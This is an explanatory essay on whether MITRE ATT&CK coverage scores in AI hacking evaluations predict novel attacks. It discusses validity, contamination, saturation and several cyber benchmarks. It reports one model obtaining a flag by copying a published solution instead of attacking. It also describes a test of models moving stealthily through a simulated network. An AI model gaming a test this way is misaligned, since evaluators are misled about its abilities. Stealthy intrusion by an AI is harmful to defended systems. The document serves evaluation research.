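# Does coverage of known ATT&amp;CK techniques predict new attack methods by AI?

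## What ATT&amp;CK records and how technique coverage is counted

MITRE ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge) is a public catalog of what attackers do when they break into computer systems. MITRE, an American nonprofit, built the first version in 2013 and released it in May 2015 with 96 techniques. Security teams now use it as a common vocabulary. For example, an analyst can write T1566 in a report, and readers at other companies will know that it means phishing.

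People who test AI models for hacking ability often report the number of ATT&amp;CK techniques a result covers, and a high number looks like evidence of a dangerous model. It is harder to tell whether it is also evidence that the model could come up with an attack nobody has seen before. That depends first on what MITRE lets into the catalog and what the tester counted.

*MITRE ATT&CK®*, the catalog's design paper (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018; revised March 2020), traces the catalog to a MITRE research project called FMX. One team imitated known attackers inside a live part of MITRE's own network, and another team tried to catch them. To score the defenders, MITRE needed a list of what real attackers had done. The main measure of success was how well the defenders detected "documented adversary behavior", which the catalog still records.

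### One intrusion at four levels

ATT&CK describes behavior at four levels. A tactic is an attacker's goal at a given step. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a more specific version of the technique. A procedure is the exact way one attacker carried out the technique in one case.

Take an invented attack on a company's payroll system. The intruder emails a clerk a fake invoice, and the clerk opens it. From the clerk's computer the intruder looks up how the network is set up, copies login secrets out of the computer's memory, and uses them to change a balance in the payroll database. An analyst who wrote up the case in ATT&amp;CK's terms would end up with something like this:

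| Step | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk opens the invoice | Initial Access | Phishing | Spearphishing Attachment | One email in a real supplier's name, sent to one clerk |
| The intruder looks around | Discovery | System Network Configuration Discovery | None fits | One standard Windows command |
| The intruder takes login secrets | Credential Access | OS Credential Dumping | LSASS Memory (a Windows process that handles logins) | This intruder's tool, on this computer |
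| The intruder changes a balance | Impact | Data Manipulation | Stored Data Manipulation | One altered figure in the payroll database |

Coverage figures normally count the technique and sub-technique columns. Nobody can count the last column, procedures, in the same way. MITRE lists known procedures as examples on each technique's page, but attackers keep changing how they work, and Strom and colleagues concede that it is difficult to know all the procedures in advance. One technique or sub-technique may include dozens of procedures.

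A single action can also count as several ATT&CK entries. In an example from Strom and colleagues, one theft of credentials falls under three entries: one for the scripting tool, one for hiding code inside another running program, and one for reading the login process's memory.

The table also doesn't show the order of an attack's steps, how long they took or how skilled the intruder was. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the tactics as unordered, and an intrusion need not include all of them. The payroll attack would get the same set of identifiers whether it took ten minutes or ten months, and whether the intruder picked each step cleverly or tried a hundred failed ones first.

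### How a behavior gets into the catalog

Most entries come from public reports about advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled groups, often working for governments, that pursue a target over a long period. MITRE's staff draw on threat intelligence reports, conference talks, blogs, social media, code repositories and malware samples. They do not accept leaked or classified material as a source on these groups.

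The rule is that there should be evidence of use, but the design paper is fairly relaxed about what counts as evidence. Strom and colleagues sort it into four grades:

- **Reported:** a public source describes real attackers using the behavior.
- **Reported, non-public:** the evidence of use is private, though public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share.
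- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, shows anyone using it.

The last grade can qualify so that ATT&amp;CK can include offensive research, meaning attack methods that security researchers publish and that red teams (people an organization asks to attack its own systems as a test) then use. MITRE's staff judged case by case whether such a method was useful enough, and likely enough to spread, to deserve an entry. They reasoned that real attackers have been known to adopt published methods.

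MITRE's current *Contribute* page is stricter. It rules out hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and behavior that only red teams have shown, unless there is evidence that real adversaries use it. Yet MITRE still says in its FAQ that it draws on public research into new techniques because attackers often adopt them quickly. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but the *Contribute* page is the safer guide to how MITRE treats new submissions today, because it is more specific and lists what MITRE will reject. Some older entries may well have been accepted under the looser rule.

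On the strict reading, a method that an AI model invents during a laboratory test does not belong in the catalog. It could qualify once a real attacker has used it and someone has reported that use.

That second condition excludes many attacks. The vast majority of the incidents that organizations discover never become public, according to Strom and colleagues, and undiscovered intrusions can't be reported. As a partial remedy, contributors can remove the sensitive details of a private case and submit only the technique, which the design paper treats as circumstantial evidence of use. But MITRE now prioritizes contributions with clear public references, which puts private cases at a disadvantage.

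The gaps also follow patterns. Fewer reports of persistent groups exist for Linux and Mac systems than for Windows, so MITRE had less evidence for those systems. Analysts also tend to favor techniques that are new and interesting or that come to mind easily. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings*, a project to collect raw records of techniques in use, was meant to help counter this bias. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warns in *Best Practices for MITRE ATT&CK® Mapping*, its guide for people who label attacks with ATT&CK entries, "Not every adversary behavior is documented in ATT&CK."

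A new behavior may not get its own entry, even when there is good evidence for it. MITRE can add a technique, add a sub-technique, or widen the description of an existing entry. Strom and colleagues discuss SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a badly built website to pass commands to its database. Although it is one of the most common weaknesses on the web and software exists to exploit it automatically, they put it under a broad technique called Exploit Public-Facing Application instead of giving it a separate entry.

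A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An attacker who breaks into a public web server through a zero-day and one who runs a free tool against a flaw the vendor patched years ago have both used the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. The technique identifier does not show which kind of flaw was used, a large difference for anyone interested in new attacks. This follows from the design, since Strom and colleagues state that ATT&amp;CK is not an exhaustive list of ways to attack software and point to two other MITRE catalogs that come closer to that.

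### The size of the catalog

Version 20 of ATT&amp;CK came out on October 13, 2026. MITRE's release notes, *Updates* (2026), list 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the Enterprise catalog, including some new entries about AI. This catalog covers company networks and cloud services, and its techniques and sub-techniques total 706. MITRE keeps separate catalogs for mobile devices and industrial control systems, with 78 techniques each. Coverage claims that mention only "ATT&amp;CK" usually mean Enterprise, but this is worth checking.

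MITRE revises the catalog about twice a year, and some of the changes have little to do with attackers. The clearest example is the introduction of sub-techniques. In the trial version published in March 2020, the number of Enterprise techniques fell by 41%, from 266 to 156, because MITRE had grouped the same kinds of behavior into broader techniques, with 260 sub-techniques beneath them (MITRE's *Updates*, 2020). MITRE has also changed the tactics. In April 2026, it split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE's *Updates*, 2026).

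A coverage percentage means little without the ATT&CK version and the unit of counting. The difference between a 2019 figure and a 2026 figure partly reflects changes in how MITRE organizes the catalog.

### Three figures that share one name

In its oldest sense, used by defenders, coverage is the share of ATT&CK techniques that an organization can detect on its own network. Even this definition is ambiguous, because an organization could count a technique as covered when it logs the relevant activity, or only when an analyst gets an alert.

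Strom and colleagues use the discovery step from the payroll attack to show the problem. Office staff often run that Windows command to fix connection problems, so an alert on every use would give analysts too many alerts to review, and a log may be enough. But an intruder can get the same information with a different command, which a log of the first would miss. They advise against expecting to cover every technique, or every procedure within one technique, and say that anyone who claims coverage should be able to name the procedures they mean.

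Later work at MITRE found the same problem. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high technique coverage could hide specific implementations that the Windows detection rules missed. Another of the center's studies, of 144 detection rules, found that their ATT&amp;CK labels alone did not show how deep or how good the detection was. Both studies are about defense, but the problem is in the labels, so it also affects an AI test that uses them.

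AI testers use the word in two further ways, and reports do not always make clear which one they mean.

One kind of coverage is the share of ATT&CK entries that a test suite includes. Someone tags each task in the suite with the entries it involves. Some are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. Others take place in a cyber range, a simulated network where people can test attacks safely. This coverage describes the suite, so it would be the same even if the model failed every task or nobody had run a model on it.

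The other figure is the share of entries that a model performs successfully, which is what most readers think they are getting. It depends on both the model and its scaffolding, the code and tools around it that let it act over many steps. The same model may pass more tasks with better scaffolding. The figure also depends on what the tester accepts as a pass, such as whether one success in ten attempts counts. A pass shows that the model carried out one procedure in one setting, which is little evidence that it can carry out the other procedures under the same entry.

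A hypothetical example shows how much these figures can differ. Suppose a suite has tasks tagged to 120 of the 706 entries in version 20, and those entries belong to 68 of the 227 techniques. A model passes the tasks for 60 of those 120 entries.

| What someone counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries the suite includes | 120 of 706 | 17% |
| Parent techniques the suite includes | 68 of 227 | 30% |
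| Entries in the suite that the model performs | 60 of 120 | 50% |
| Entries in the whole catalog that the model performs | 60 of 706 | 8.5% |

All four figures are correct, and each could loosely be called "ATT&amp;CK coverage". The 17% and 30% figures differ only in the unit counted. Counting by parent technique treats a technique as covered if the suite includes any part of it. For example, Phishing has four sub-techniques, which makes five entries including the parent. A suite whose only phishing task is about email attachments, and is tagged to that sub-technique, includes one of the five entries, but Phishing counts as fully covered in the second row.

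The rate falls from 50% to 8.5% because the second figure also counts the 586 entries for which the suite had no tasks. The model failed only 60 entries. Reading 8.5% as a low level of skill therefore treats untested entries as failures. The 50% would be a fair estimate for the whole catalog only if the 120 tested entries were something like a random sample, but testers are more likely to pick entries that are easy to set up and score.

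These percentages also give each entry the same weight. Typing a standard command to see how a network is set up counts as much as stealing login secrets from memory. The 8.5% figure would overstate the model's ability if its 60 passes were mostly routine commands, and seriously understate it if they included a break-in through a zero-day. The percentage alone doesn't show which kinds of technique the model passed.

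## The argument against coverage and how to test it

The case against using ATT&CK coverage to judge whether a model could produce new attacks fits in three lines:

1. ATT&CK records what attackers have already done.
2. The most serious things an AI model could do in an attack may have no past record.
3. Therefore, ATT&CK coverage cannot measure them.

Coverage here means the share of catalog tasks that a model performs successfully, not the share that a test suite includes.

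The first premise is nearly right, although a few older entries may lack any reported use. The second is harder to check, because nobody can list attacks that have not happened yet, but it is plausible enough to accept for now.

Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. The premises show that the catalog doesn't contain the new attacks, but the conclusion requires that success on cataloged attacks doesn't predict success on new ones. Examiners can use a driving test on a few streets near the test center to judge how someone will drive in other cities, because driving in both places takes much the same skill.

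Hacking may be similar. A model that can read unfamiliar code and recover from a failed step can use those abilities in an old attack or a new one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to find and exploit software flaws, and attributes the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggested much the same after evaluating another developer's model, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026).

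However, general ability does not fully explain skill at hacking. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was comparable to its Mythos 5 model on many evaluations but weaker at offensive hacking, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, the next version of Mythos, Anthropic reported that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations. So some of the skill is specific to hacking, and it is an open question how much of this specific skill carries over from old attacks to new ones.

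The dispute can therefore be tested by checking whether a model's coverage score helps to forecast its success at new attacks. Critics claim that it does not. The answer could well depend on what is new about those attacks.

### Five ways an attack can be new

The invented payroll attack from the previous section can be varied to show the possibilities.

| What is new | Example | What the technique labels register |
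|---|---|---|
| A procedure within a known technique | The intruder writes a new tool to copy login secrets from memory | The same label as any other theft of this type |
| A flaw, exploited in a known way | The intruder gets in through a zero-day in a public web server | The same label as for a flaw patched years ago |
| A combination of known techniques | The intruder links familiar steps in a way nobody has linked them before | A label for each step and none for the link, though the set of labels may look unusual |
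| A technique | The intruder reaches a familiar goal by a method that fits no entry | No label, or a broad one that fits badly, until MITRE adds or widens an entry |
| Speed or scale | The intruder hits 10,000 payroll systems in an afternoon | The same labels as for one attack over ten months |

None of these labels marks the attack as new on the day it happens. But coverage is better placed to predict some of the five cases than others. If the attack uses a new procedure or exploits a new flaw, the suite can already include tasks for the same technique, and the new task is fairly close to the old ones. A new technique is further from anything in the suite. A pass mark doesn't measure time or number of targets, so any prediction about speed or scale would have to come from the general ability behind the pass.

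Much of the public evidence about Mythos Preview concerns new flaws of familiar types. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews that evidence and cites Mozilla, which rates the model as highly as elite security researchers but reports no entirely new classes of vulnerability. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found that the model could chain minor bugs into serious exploits. This is closer to a new combination, but it combines flaws rather than ATT&CK techniques. These abilities are serious, yet they may all fit under ATT&CK entries that are years old. The second premise is therefore ambiguous, since an attack whose procedure is unrecorded can still use a recorded technique.

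Risk assessors do not always distinguish between these kinds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes "novel/expert attack creation" as one element of a danger threshold and defines it as generating new *or* sophisticated strategies that a skilled attacker would recognize as effective, so a model that carried out an old attack with great skill would qualify. The paper has a separate element for changes in tactics, techniques or procedures that significantly alter how attackers work, and it recommends capture-the-flag tests as "invaluable" for judging both. The puzzles in such tests already have known solutions, so their value for detecting novelty is disputed, though the recommendation may be right.

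### Content validity and predictive validity

Testing specialists distinguish two properties that the argument treats as one. Content validity is how well a test's tasks represent the subject it is meant to cover, and predictive validity is how well its score forecasts a separate outcome. A test can have one without the other. For example, a written exam on road signs represents driving poorly but might still predict accidents if careful people study harder for it.

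The critics' argument and much of the case for ATT&CK both concern what a test contains. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) calls for new benchmarks based on the attack lifecycle in MITRE's catalog, because existing ones omit critical steps such as command and control (communicating with machines the attacker has already taken over). A test can't measure an AI's ability at a step it omits, so this is a good reason to use ATT&CK when designing a test of known attacks, but it is not evidence that the resulting score predicts anything about unknown ones.

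*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that the standard inference in machine learning is from a benchmark score to performance on unseen examples drawn at random from the same population. New attack methods are not a random draw from the ATT&CK catalog, and some are new precisely because they differ from everything in it. Extending a coverage score to them therefore requires separate evidence.

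AI testers often don't collect such evidence. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks, of which 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, meaning that the test measures the ability it claims to measure. Only 16.0% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks and 53 models, argues that researchers have established construct validity for few benchmarks, if any, so checking a new benchmark against an old one may mean checking it against an invalid one.

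A critic who calls ATT&CK coverage useless for predicting new attacks must show that, across a wide range of models, those with higher coverage do no better on new attacks. An example of an attack missing from ATT&CK is not enough. Someone who relies on coverage must show that it does predict success on new attacks. If they already know a model's release date and general ability, they should also show that adding coverage improves the prediction.

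That last condition is hard to meet because newer models are better at almost everything. Zhu took scores on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard and predicted scores on each of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation between models on the benchmark held out. This gives some support to using old tests in place of new ones, although the benchmarks did not test hacking. But release timing and scale alone explained 46% of the variation. A similar correlation between ATT&CK coverage and new attacks might mean only that recent models do well at both.

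Results from commonsense reasoning are less encouraging. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 23 models from six families on four well-known commonsense tests and eight other tasks that should require related reasoning. They fitted a formula on five families, used it to predict the sixth family's scores on the eight tasks, and repeated this for each family. Their baseline used only model size and scores on three tests of other subjects. Adding the commonsense scores clearly improved the predictions for two of the eight tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about physically plausible events. The gain was smaller for a third task and inconsistent or absent for the rest. On average, a model's rank shifted six places between the four tests and the eight tasks.

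Two of their findings should worry people who build suites around ATT&CK labels. Overall, tests correlated less well with tasks on the same subject, such as social reasoning, than with tasks on different subjects. Cleaned-up versions of the old tests also predicted the new tasks no better than the originals did. By analogy, adding more entries to an ATT&CK suite would improve its content validity but might not improve its predictive validity. The analogy is limited because the largest of these models had 72 billion parameters and none of the tasks involved hacking, so the method applies to ATT&CK suites better than the results do.

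### A direct test

Applied to ATT&CK coverage, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Choose a few dozen models from several developers, from weak to strong, and give them all the same scaffolding, time and budget.
2. Score each model on tasks for ATT&CK techniques that were public well before its training data ends. Call the share it passes *x*.
3. Score each model on tasks built from methods published after the training data of *every* model in the study ends, without internet access. Call this share *y*.
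4. Set aside one developer's models, fit a formula that predicts *y* from *x* on the others, and apply it to the models set aside. Repeat for each developer.
5. Make the same predictions from release date and a general ability score, first without *x* and then with it.

A common measure of success is R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)², where *y* is a model's actual score, *ŷ* is its predicted score, *ȳ* is the average actual score, and Σ is the sum over all models. An R² of 1 means every prediction was exact. An R² of 0 means the predictions were no better than giving every model the average score, and a negative value means they were worse.

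If R² in step 4 is clearly above zero, coverage predicts new attacks to some extent. If adding *x* to the formula in step 5 raises R², coverage also adds to what the assessor already knew. The critics are right if R² stays near zero in a study large enough to detect a useful link. The testers should write down beforehand how large a rise would count.

They should also report *y* separately for each kind of novelty. Otherwise a forecast that works for new flaws but is useless for new techniques, or the reverse, could look good overall. For speed and scale, *y* would have to be something like the time to finish or the number of targets reached.

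*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) carried out parts of such a test, though not with ATT&CK coverage. Its benchmark has 1,507 old flaws from 188 software projects. A model gets the code and a short description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The paper compared four models' success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

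| Model | Success before cutoff | Success after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |

None of the four differences is statistically significant, but this only weakly supports the idea that skill on old flaws carries over, because the results don't rule out a large drop. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about four points, and an ordinary 95% interval around that drop runs from about zero to eight points. A drop of eight points would eliminate most of its original success rate.

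Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 search 431 projects for flaws that nobody had reported. GPT-4.1 found 7 and GPT-5 found 22. The models ranked in the same order on the old flaws, and Wang and colleagues suggest on this basis that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability. Two models are far too few to show that, because a benchmark unrelated to real-world ability would still rank them correctly half the time. The new flaws were also mostly of a familiar type, because CyberGym's method detects errors in how programs handle memory. Even if CyberGym scores did predict how many such flaws a model finds, that would not settle whether they predict new techniques.

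### Contamination, small samples and the choice of tasks

Contamination occurs when test material is in a model's training data, so the model can pass from memory. *OpenAnt* (2026) cites an analysis of software engineering benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times higher on leaked samples. ATT&CK tasks could easily be contaminated, since the catalog and most of the reports behind it are public.

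Contamination inflates *x*, perhaps more for some models than for others. Uneven inflation would weaken the link between *x* and *y*. Critics might then blame the catalog for the poor prediction, even though fresh tasks on the same techniques would have predicted *y* better.

One remedy is to sort tasks by date. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorized attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), sorts them by each model's training cutoff and counts undisclosed flaws as new. This is reasonable for checking one model for contamination but awkward for comparing models, because each model gets a different set of "new" tasks, and one set may be harder than another.

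Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, used a single date instead. They tested Anthropic's models on attacks against smart contracts, which are programs that hold money on a blockchain, and included only the 12 attacks reported after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 within eight attempts each, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would also do so about 5% of the time.

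Samples this small are common because recent material is scarce. *SEC-bench* (2025) checked for contamination with 15 tasks from before the cutoff and 15 from after it, and found no consistent advantage on the older ones. Several of the differences it reports are about 6.7 percentage points, or one task out of 15.

The number of models matters as much as the number of tasks, since each model supplies one pair of scores. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so coverage might predict very well or not at all. Testers can't fix this by counting one model at several reasoning settings as several models, because those results are near-duplicates. Zhu checked for this duplication by reducing the data to one row per model.

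Testing on zero-days avoids contamination because a model can't remember a flaw that nobody knew about. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for moving from old flaws to searches for unknown ones. Scoring is difficult, though. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a program has, so testers can't calculate what share a model found, and the number found depends on how much the tester spends. After Mythos Preview's release, reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations rose far above their 2025 level, but Epoch AI cautions that a surge in spending on the search may explain much of the rise. A direct test would need to give every model the same budget and the same programs.

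How the testers choose the new tasks can also decide the result. If they pick the most spectacular attacks of the year, nearly every model will fail, and coverage will look useless. It is fairer to list all suitable methods first published in a fixed period and draw from the list at random. The date of first publication matters because a new ATT&CK entry may describe something attackers have done for years, or may only reflect a reorganization of the catalog.

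The old and new tasks should also be similar in length and format. In late 2025 the security company Irregular reported in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that models did well on self-contained puzzles and struggled in large, open-ended environments. If the old tasks are puzzles and the new ones are whole networks, a weak correlation may reflect that difference rather than novelty.

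Testers shouldn't drop a subject because they expect every model to fail it. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) used ATT&CK to help sort existing attacks but left out attacks on cryptography, which they judged beyond AI at the time. Irregular's hardest tier of private tasks includes reasoning about novel cryptographic constructions. Leading models' success rate across the whole tier rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late fall.

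However well the testers choose the tasks in step 3, each one comes from a method that some person or system has already found and published. The test can therefore show whether coverage predicts success on methods that are new to the model, but not whether it predicts attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Critics who mean only those attacks are making a claim that no one can check in advance, and so is anyone who says coverage would predict them.

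### Two models with the same score

Suppose testers run the direct test on two hypothetical models, A and B. Each passes 95 of 100 catalog tasks. On 20 new tasks, A solves 4 and B solves 13.

The gap on the new tasks is probably real. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear only about once in a hundred comparisons. The models have the same catalog score, so any formula that predicts from coverage alone must make the same prediction for both. Its best prediction is the average, 8.5 tasks, which is 4.5 too many for A and 4.5 too few for B.

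Now add two weaker models:

| Model | Catalog tasks passed, of 100 | New tasks solved, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 4 |
| B | 95 | 13 |
| C | 70 | 2 |
| D | 40 | 0 |

Across all four models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.73, which makes coverage a fairly good way to tell strong models from weak ones. But it doesn't help an assessor decide whether A and B need the same precautions, and assessors usually worry about the strongest models.

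Statisticians would call the catalog test saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) defines a saturated benchmark as one on which the top models score close to the highest level anyone has reached and their scores are too close to tell apart reliably. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks it studied were saturated, and saturation was more common in older ones. Keeping the test data private made little difference. A private test can still become too easy, even if models can't memorize its answers.

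Small differences between high pass rates are too noisy to support the prediction. The standard error of a pass rate *s* on *n* tasks is about √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), which is 2.2 percentage points for 95 passes out of 100. If A had passed 97 tasks and B 93, the difference could easily be luck.

Chance also makes real links harder to detect. Suppose the true pass rates of a large group of leading models have a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds random error with a standard deviation of about 2.2 points to their scores. Only about 17% of the variance in scores would then reflect real differences between the models. Even if true pass rates predicted success on new attacks perfectly, the expected correlation between scores and success would be only about 0.4, the square root of 0.17.

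The five failed tasks may not mean much either. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym are described too vaguely to identify, so it treats 95% as the effective maximum score. If the five failed tasks in the invented catalog test are broken too, both models have a perfect score on the rest.

Something similar has happened with real models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100% on a 35-task subset of Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, and Anthropic wrote in its Mythos Preview system card that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative". Cheng and colleagues report that on ExploitGym, a newer benchmark in which models must build working exploits for 898 flaws, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 tasks and Mythos Preview on 157. Epoch AI describes a similar confusion over Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, because many of the tests people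 first used to compare them were almost saturated. The gap became clear only with harder tests such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

A tie at 95% wouldn't separate the top models even if the catalog were an excellent guide to new attacks, so it doesn't prove the critics of ATT&CK right. The flaws in ExploitGym's tasks are all known and patched, so old problems can still separate these models if the tasks are hard enough. A tester who gets two scores of 95% could therefore start by writing harder tasks for the same techniques, and then check whether the new scores predict the 4 and the 13.

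## What AI test scores tagged to ATT&amp;CK measure

Writing harder tasks for the same techniques helps only if the technique labels are right and a model that passes a task has used the labeled technique, and testers can be wrong about both.

### How a task gets its technique label

Test designers usually pick a technique from the ATT&CK catalog, build a small practice system in which it is useful, and hide a flag (a secret piece of text) where the technique should lead. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) is an early example, with 15 challenges. One is based on T1563, in which an intruder takes over someone else's open remote session. A model passes if it reads the flag on the machine at the other end.

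The designers also assign the labels, and they can do so inconsistently. The 3CB paper says its challenges cover all 14 of ATT&CK's tactics at the time, but its table of challenges names only 13, omitting Resource Development, which is about preparing tools and accounts before an attack. The table puts a challenge about signing a program under Defense Evasion, but the results section gives that challenge the identifier T1587, which ATT&CK lists under Resource Development. This hardly affects 3CB's findings, but a suite of several hundred tasks probably has many such cases if a team that chose its own techniques can give two labels to one of its 15 challenges.

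Testers can instead run the test first and then label what the model did. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does this for 1,435 attempts by six leading models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.6 Sol, read the logs and gave each step a technique label. ATT&CK supplied labels only for reverse engineering and attacks on compiled programs, alongside two other MITRE catalogs. Labels for web attacks, cryptography and forensics came from other organizations' standards, which suggests that ATT&CK is poorly suited to many of the puzzles AI testers use.

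Labeling after the fact is difficult too. *TTPrint* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of finding ATT&CK techniques in written reports of attacks. A report may describe any number of techniques, and existing automatic methods have trouble finding them all without adding some that the report doesn't support. People may also disagree about how to label an attack. *Study survey*, from the German university FAU, asks security professionals to classify examples of attacks to measure how consistently they do it.

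### Questions about techniques

A correct label doesn't show what the model did with the technique. In the payroll attack, the intruder copied login secrets from the clerk's computer. A tester could credit a model with that technique for answering a question about it, for copying the secrets from a practice machine when told to, or for working out halfway through an attack that it needed them and then getting them. Each could add the same single entry to a coverage count.

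MITRE's own framework for testing AI models, OCCULT, has separate tests for knowledge and action. *OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice test on which DeepSeek-R1 was the first model to answer over 90% of the questions correctly. Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats* reports scores on two versions. On the short version, which asks 30 questions on 44 ATT&CK techniques, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% and Mixtral 8x22B scored 60%. On the 183-question version, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.8% and GPT-4o scored 85.2%.

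The test covers 44 techniques with only 30 questions, so some questions must count toward several techniques. Someone could report DeepSeek-R1's perfect score as success on 44 techniques, although the model had carried out none of them. The test has sensible protections against memorized answers, such as randomized usernames and network addresses. However, it can't reveal a new method, because the right answer is always one of the prewritten options.

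A model's security knowledge is also a weak guide to what it can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that question-and-answer tests alone may not reflect an attacker's higher-order skills. Milner and colleagues cite results from CAIBench, a collection of over 10,000 test items, showing that a model's security knowledge did not translate into an ability to attack or defend.

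### One technique at a time

3CB tests whether models can carry out actions, but its results are now dated. The team ran 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) lists a 73% success rate for GPT-4o, which would be 11 of the 15 challenges, and 100% coverage, which means all 15 challenges. The version of ATT&CK that 3CB used had 637 techniques and sub-techniques, so 15 challenges built from one technique each cover about 2.4% of the catalog.

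The team counted a model as capable of a challenge if it succeeded in any attempt, with any prompt or settings. The median number of attempts per model on each challenge was 20, and the maximum was 228. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. The rule makes sense for estimating the worst case, since attackers can often try again, but it is less informative about attacks in which the first failure alerts the defenders.

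The settings affected the results a lot. GPT-4o's completion rate was 24.7 percentage points higher when it wrote its commands in XML rather than JSON, a choice of text format that has nothing to do with hacking. A failed task is therefore weak evidence that a model can't perform the technique. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside groups have reportedly used scaffolding to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found.

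The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that models went from completing apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to tasks in 2025 that typically require over ten years of experience.

A pass can mislead as well. Milner and colleagues checked how the models in their study had obtained 1,056 flags:

| How the model got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack on the target | 72.9% |
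| It worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed this | 10.9% |
| There is no evidence of either | 16.2% |

In the last group, 151 flags were in plain view in the challenge, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. In one of those 17 cases, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the website it was supposed to attack. It found the organizers' published solution online and copied the flag from there. An ordinary score would count this as a pass, and if the challenge had a technique label, the model would get credit for an attack it never made.

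These shares are somewhat uncertain because the judges had to infer from the logs whether a real attack had taken place. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 runs agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an attack was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that the model had not demonstrated one. Still, requiring evidence of an attack lowered each model's score by 17.4% to 22.6%. It also changed the ranking. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.60, though six models are too few to estimate this well.

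Technique labels may give little information about exploitation, the step that matters most. In the same logs, models' techniques varied with the type of challenge while they were looking for weaknesses. Once they started exploiting a weakness, the most common label, on 40% of the steps, was just writing a script to solve the challenge.

Milner and colleagues also argue that "Technique breadth is not capability." Models used a median of 9 techniques per attempt on Cybench and recovered 36% of the flags. On a set of challenges from the training site Hack The Box, they used 5.5 and recovered 87%. But this compares sets of challenges rather than models, so it doesn't show whether models with wider repertoires perform better. Models may try more techniques on Cybench because its challenges are harder.

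### Planning and stealth

OCCULT's other two tests come closer to measuring tradecraft, meaning how an attacker chooses, combines and times methods. According to Cyber Security News, one test required a model to match a tool that maps possible attack routes through a network's user accounts. Llama 3.1 405B identified 52.5% of the high-value targets.

The other test takes place in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulation of a computer network, where the model had to spread from machine to machine without attracting attention. Llama 3.1 70B finished in 8 steps and left 32 traces that a defender could find, while Command R+ took 34 steps and left 200. A coverage count would record only whether each model had succeeded, so MITRE's counts of steps and traces add useful information. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* reported in August 2025 that the team can also measure how a model adapts over time.

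These models are old too. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

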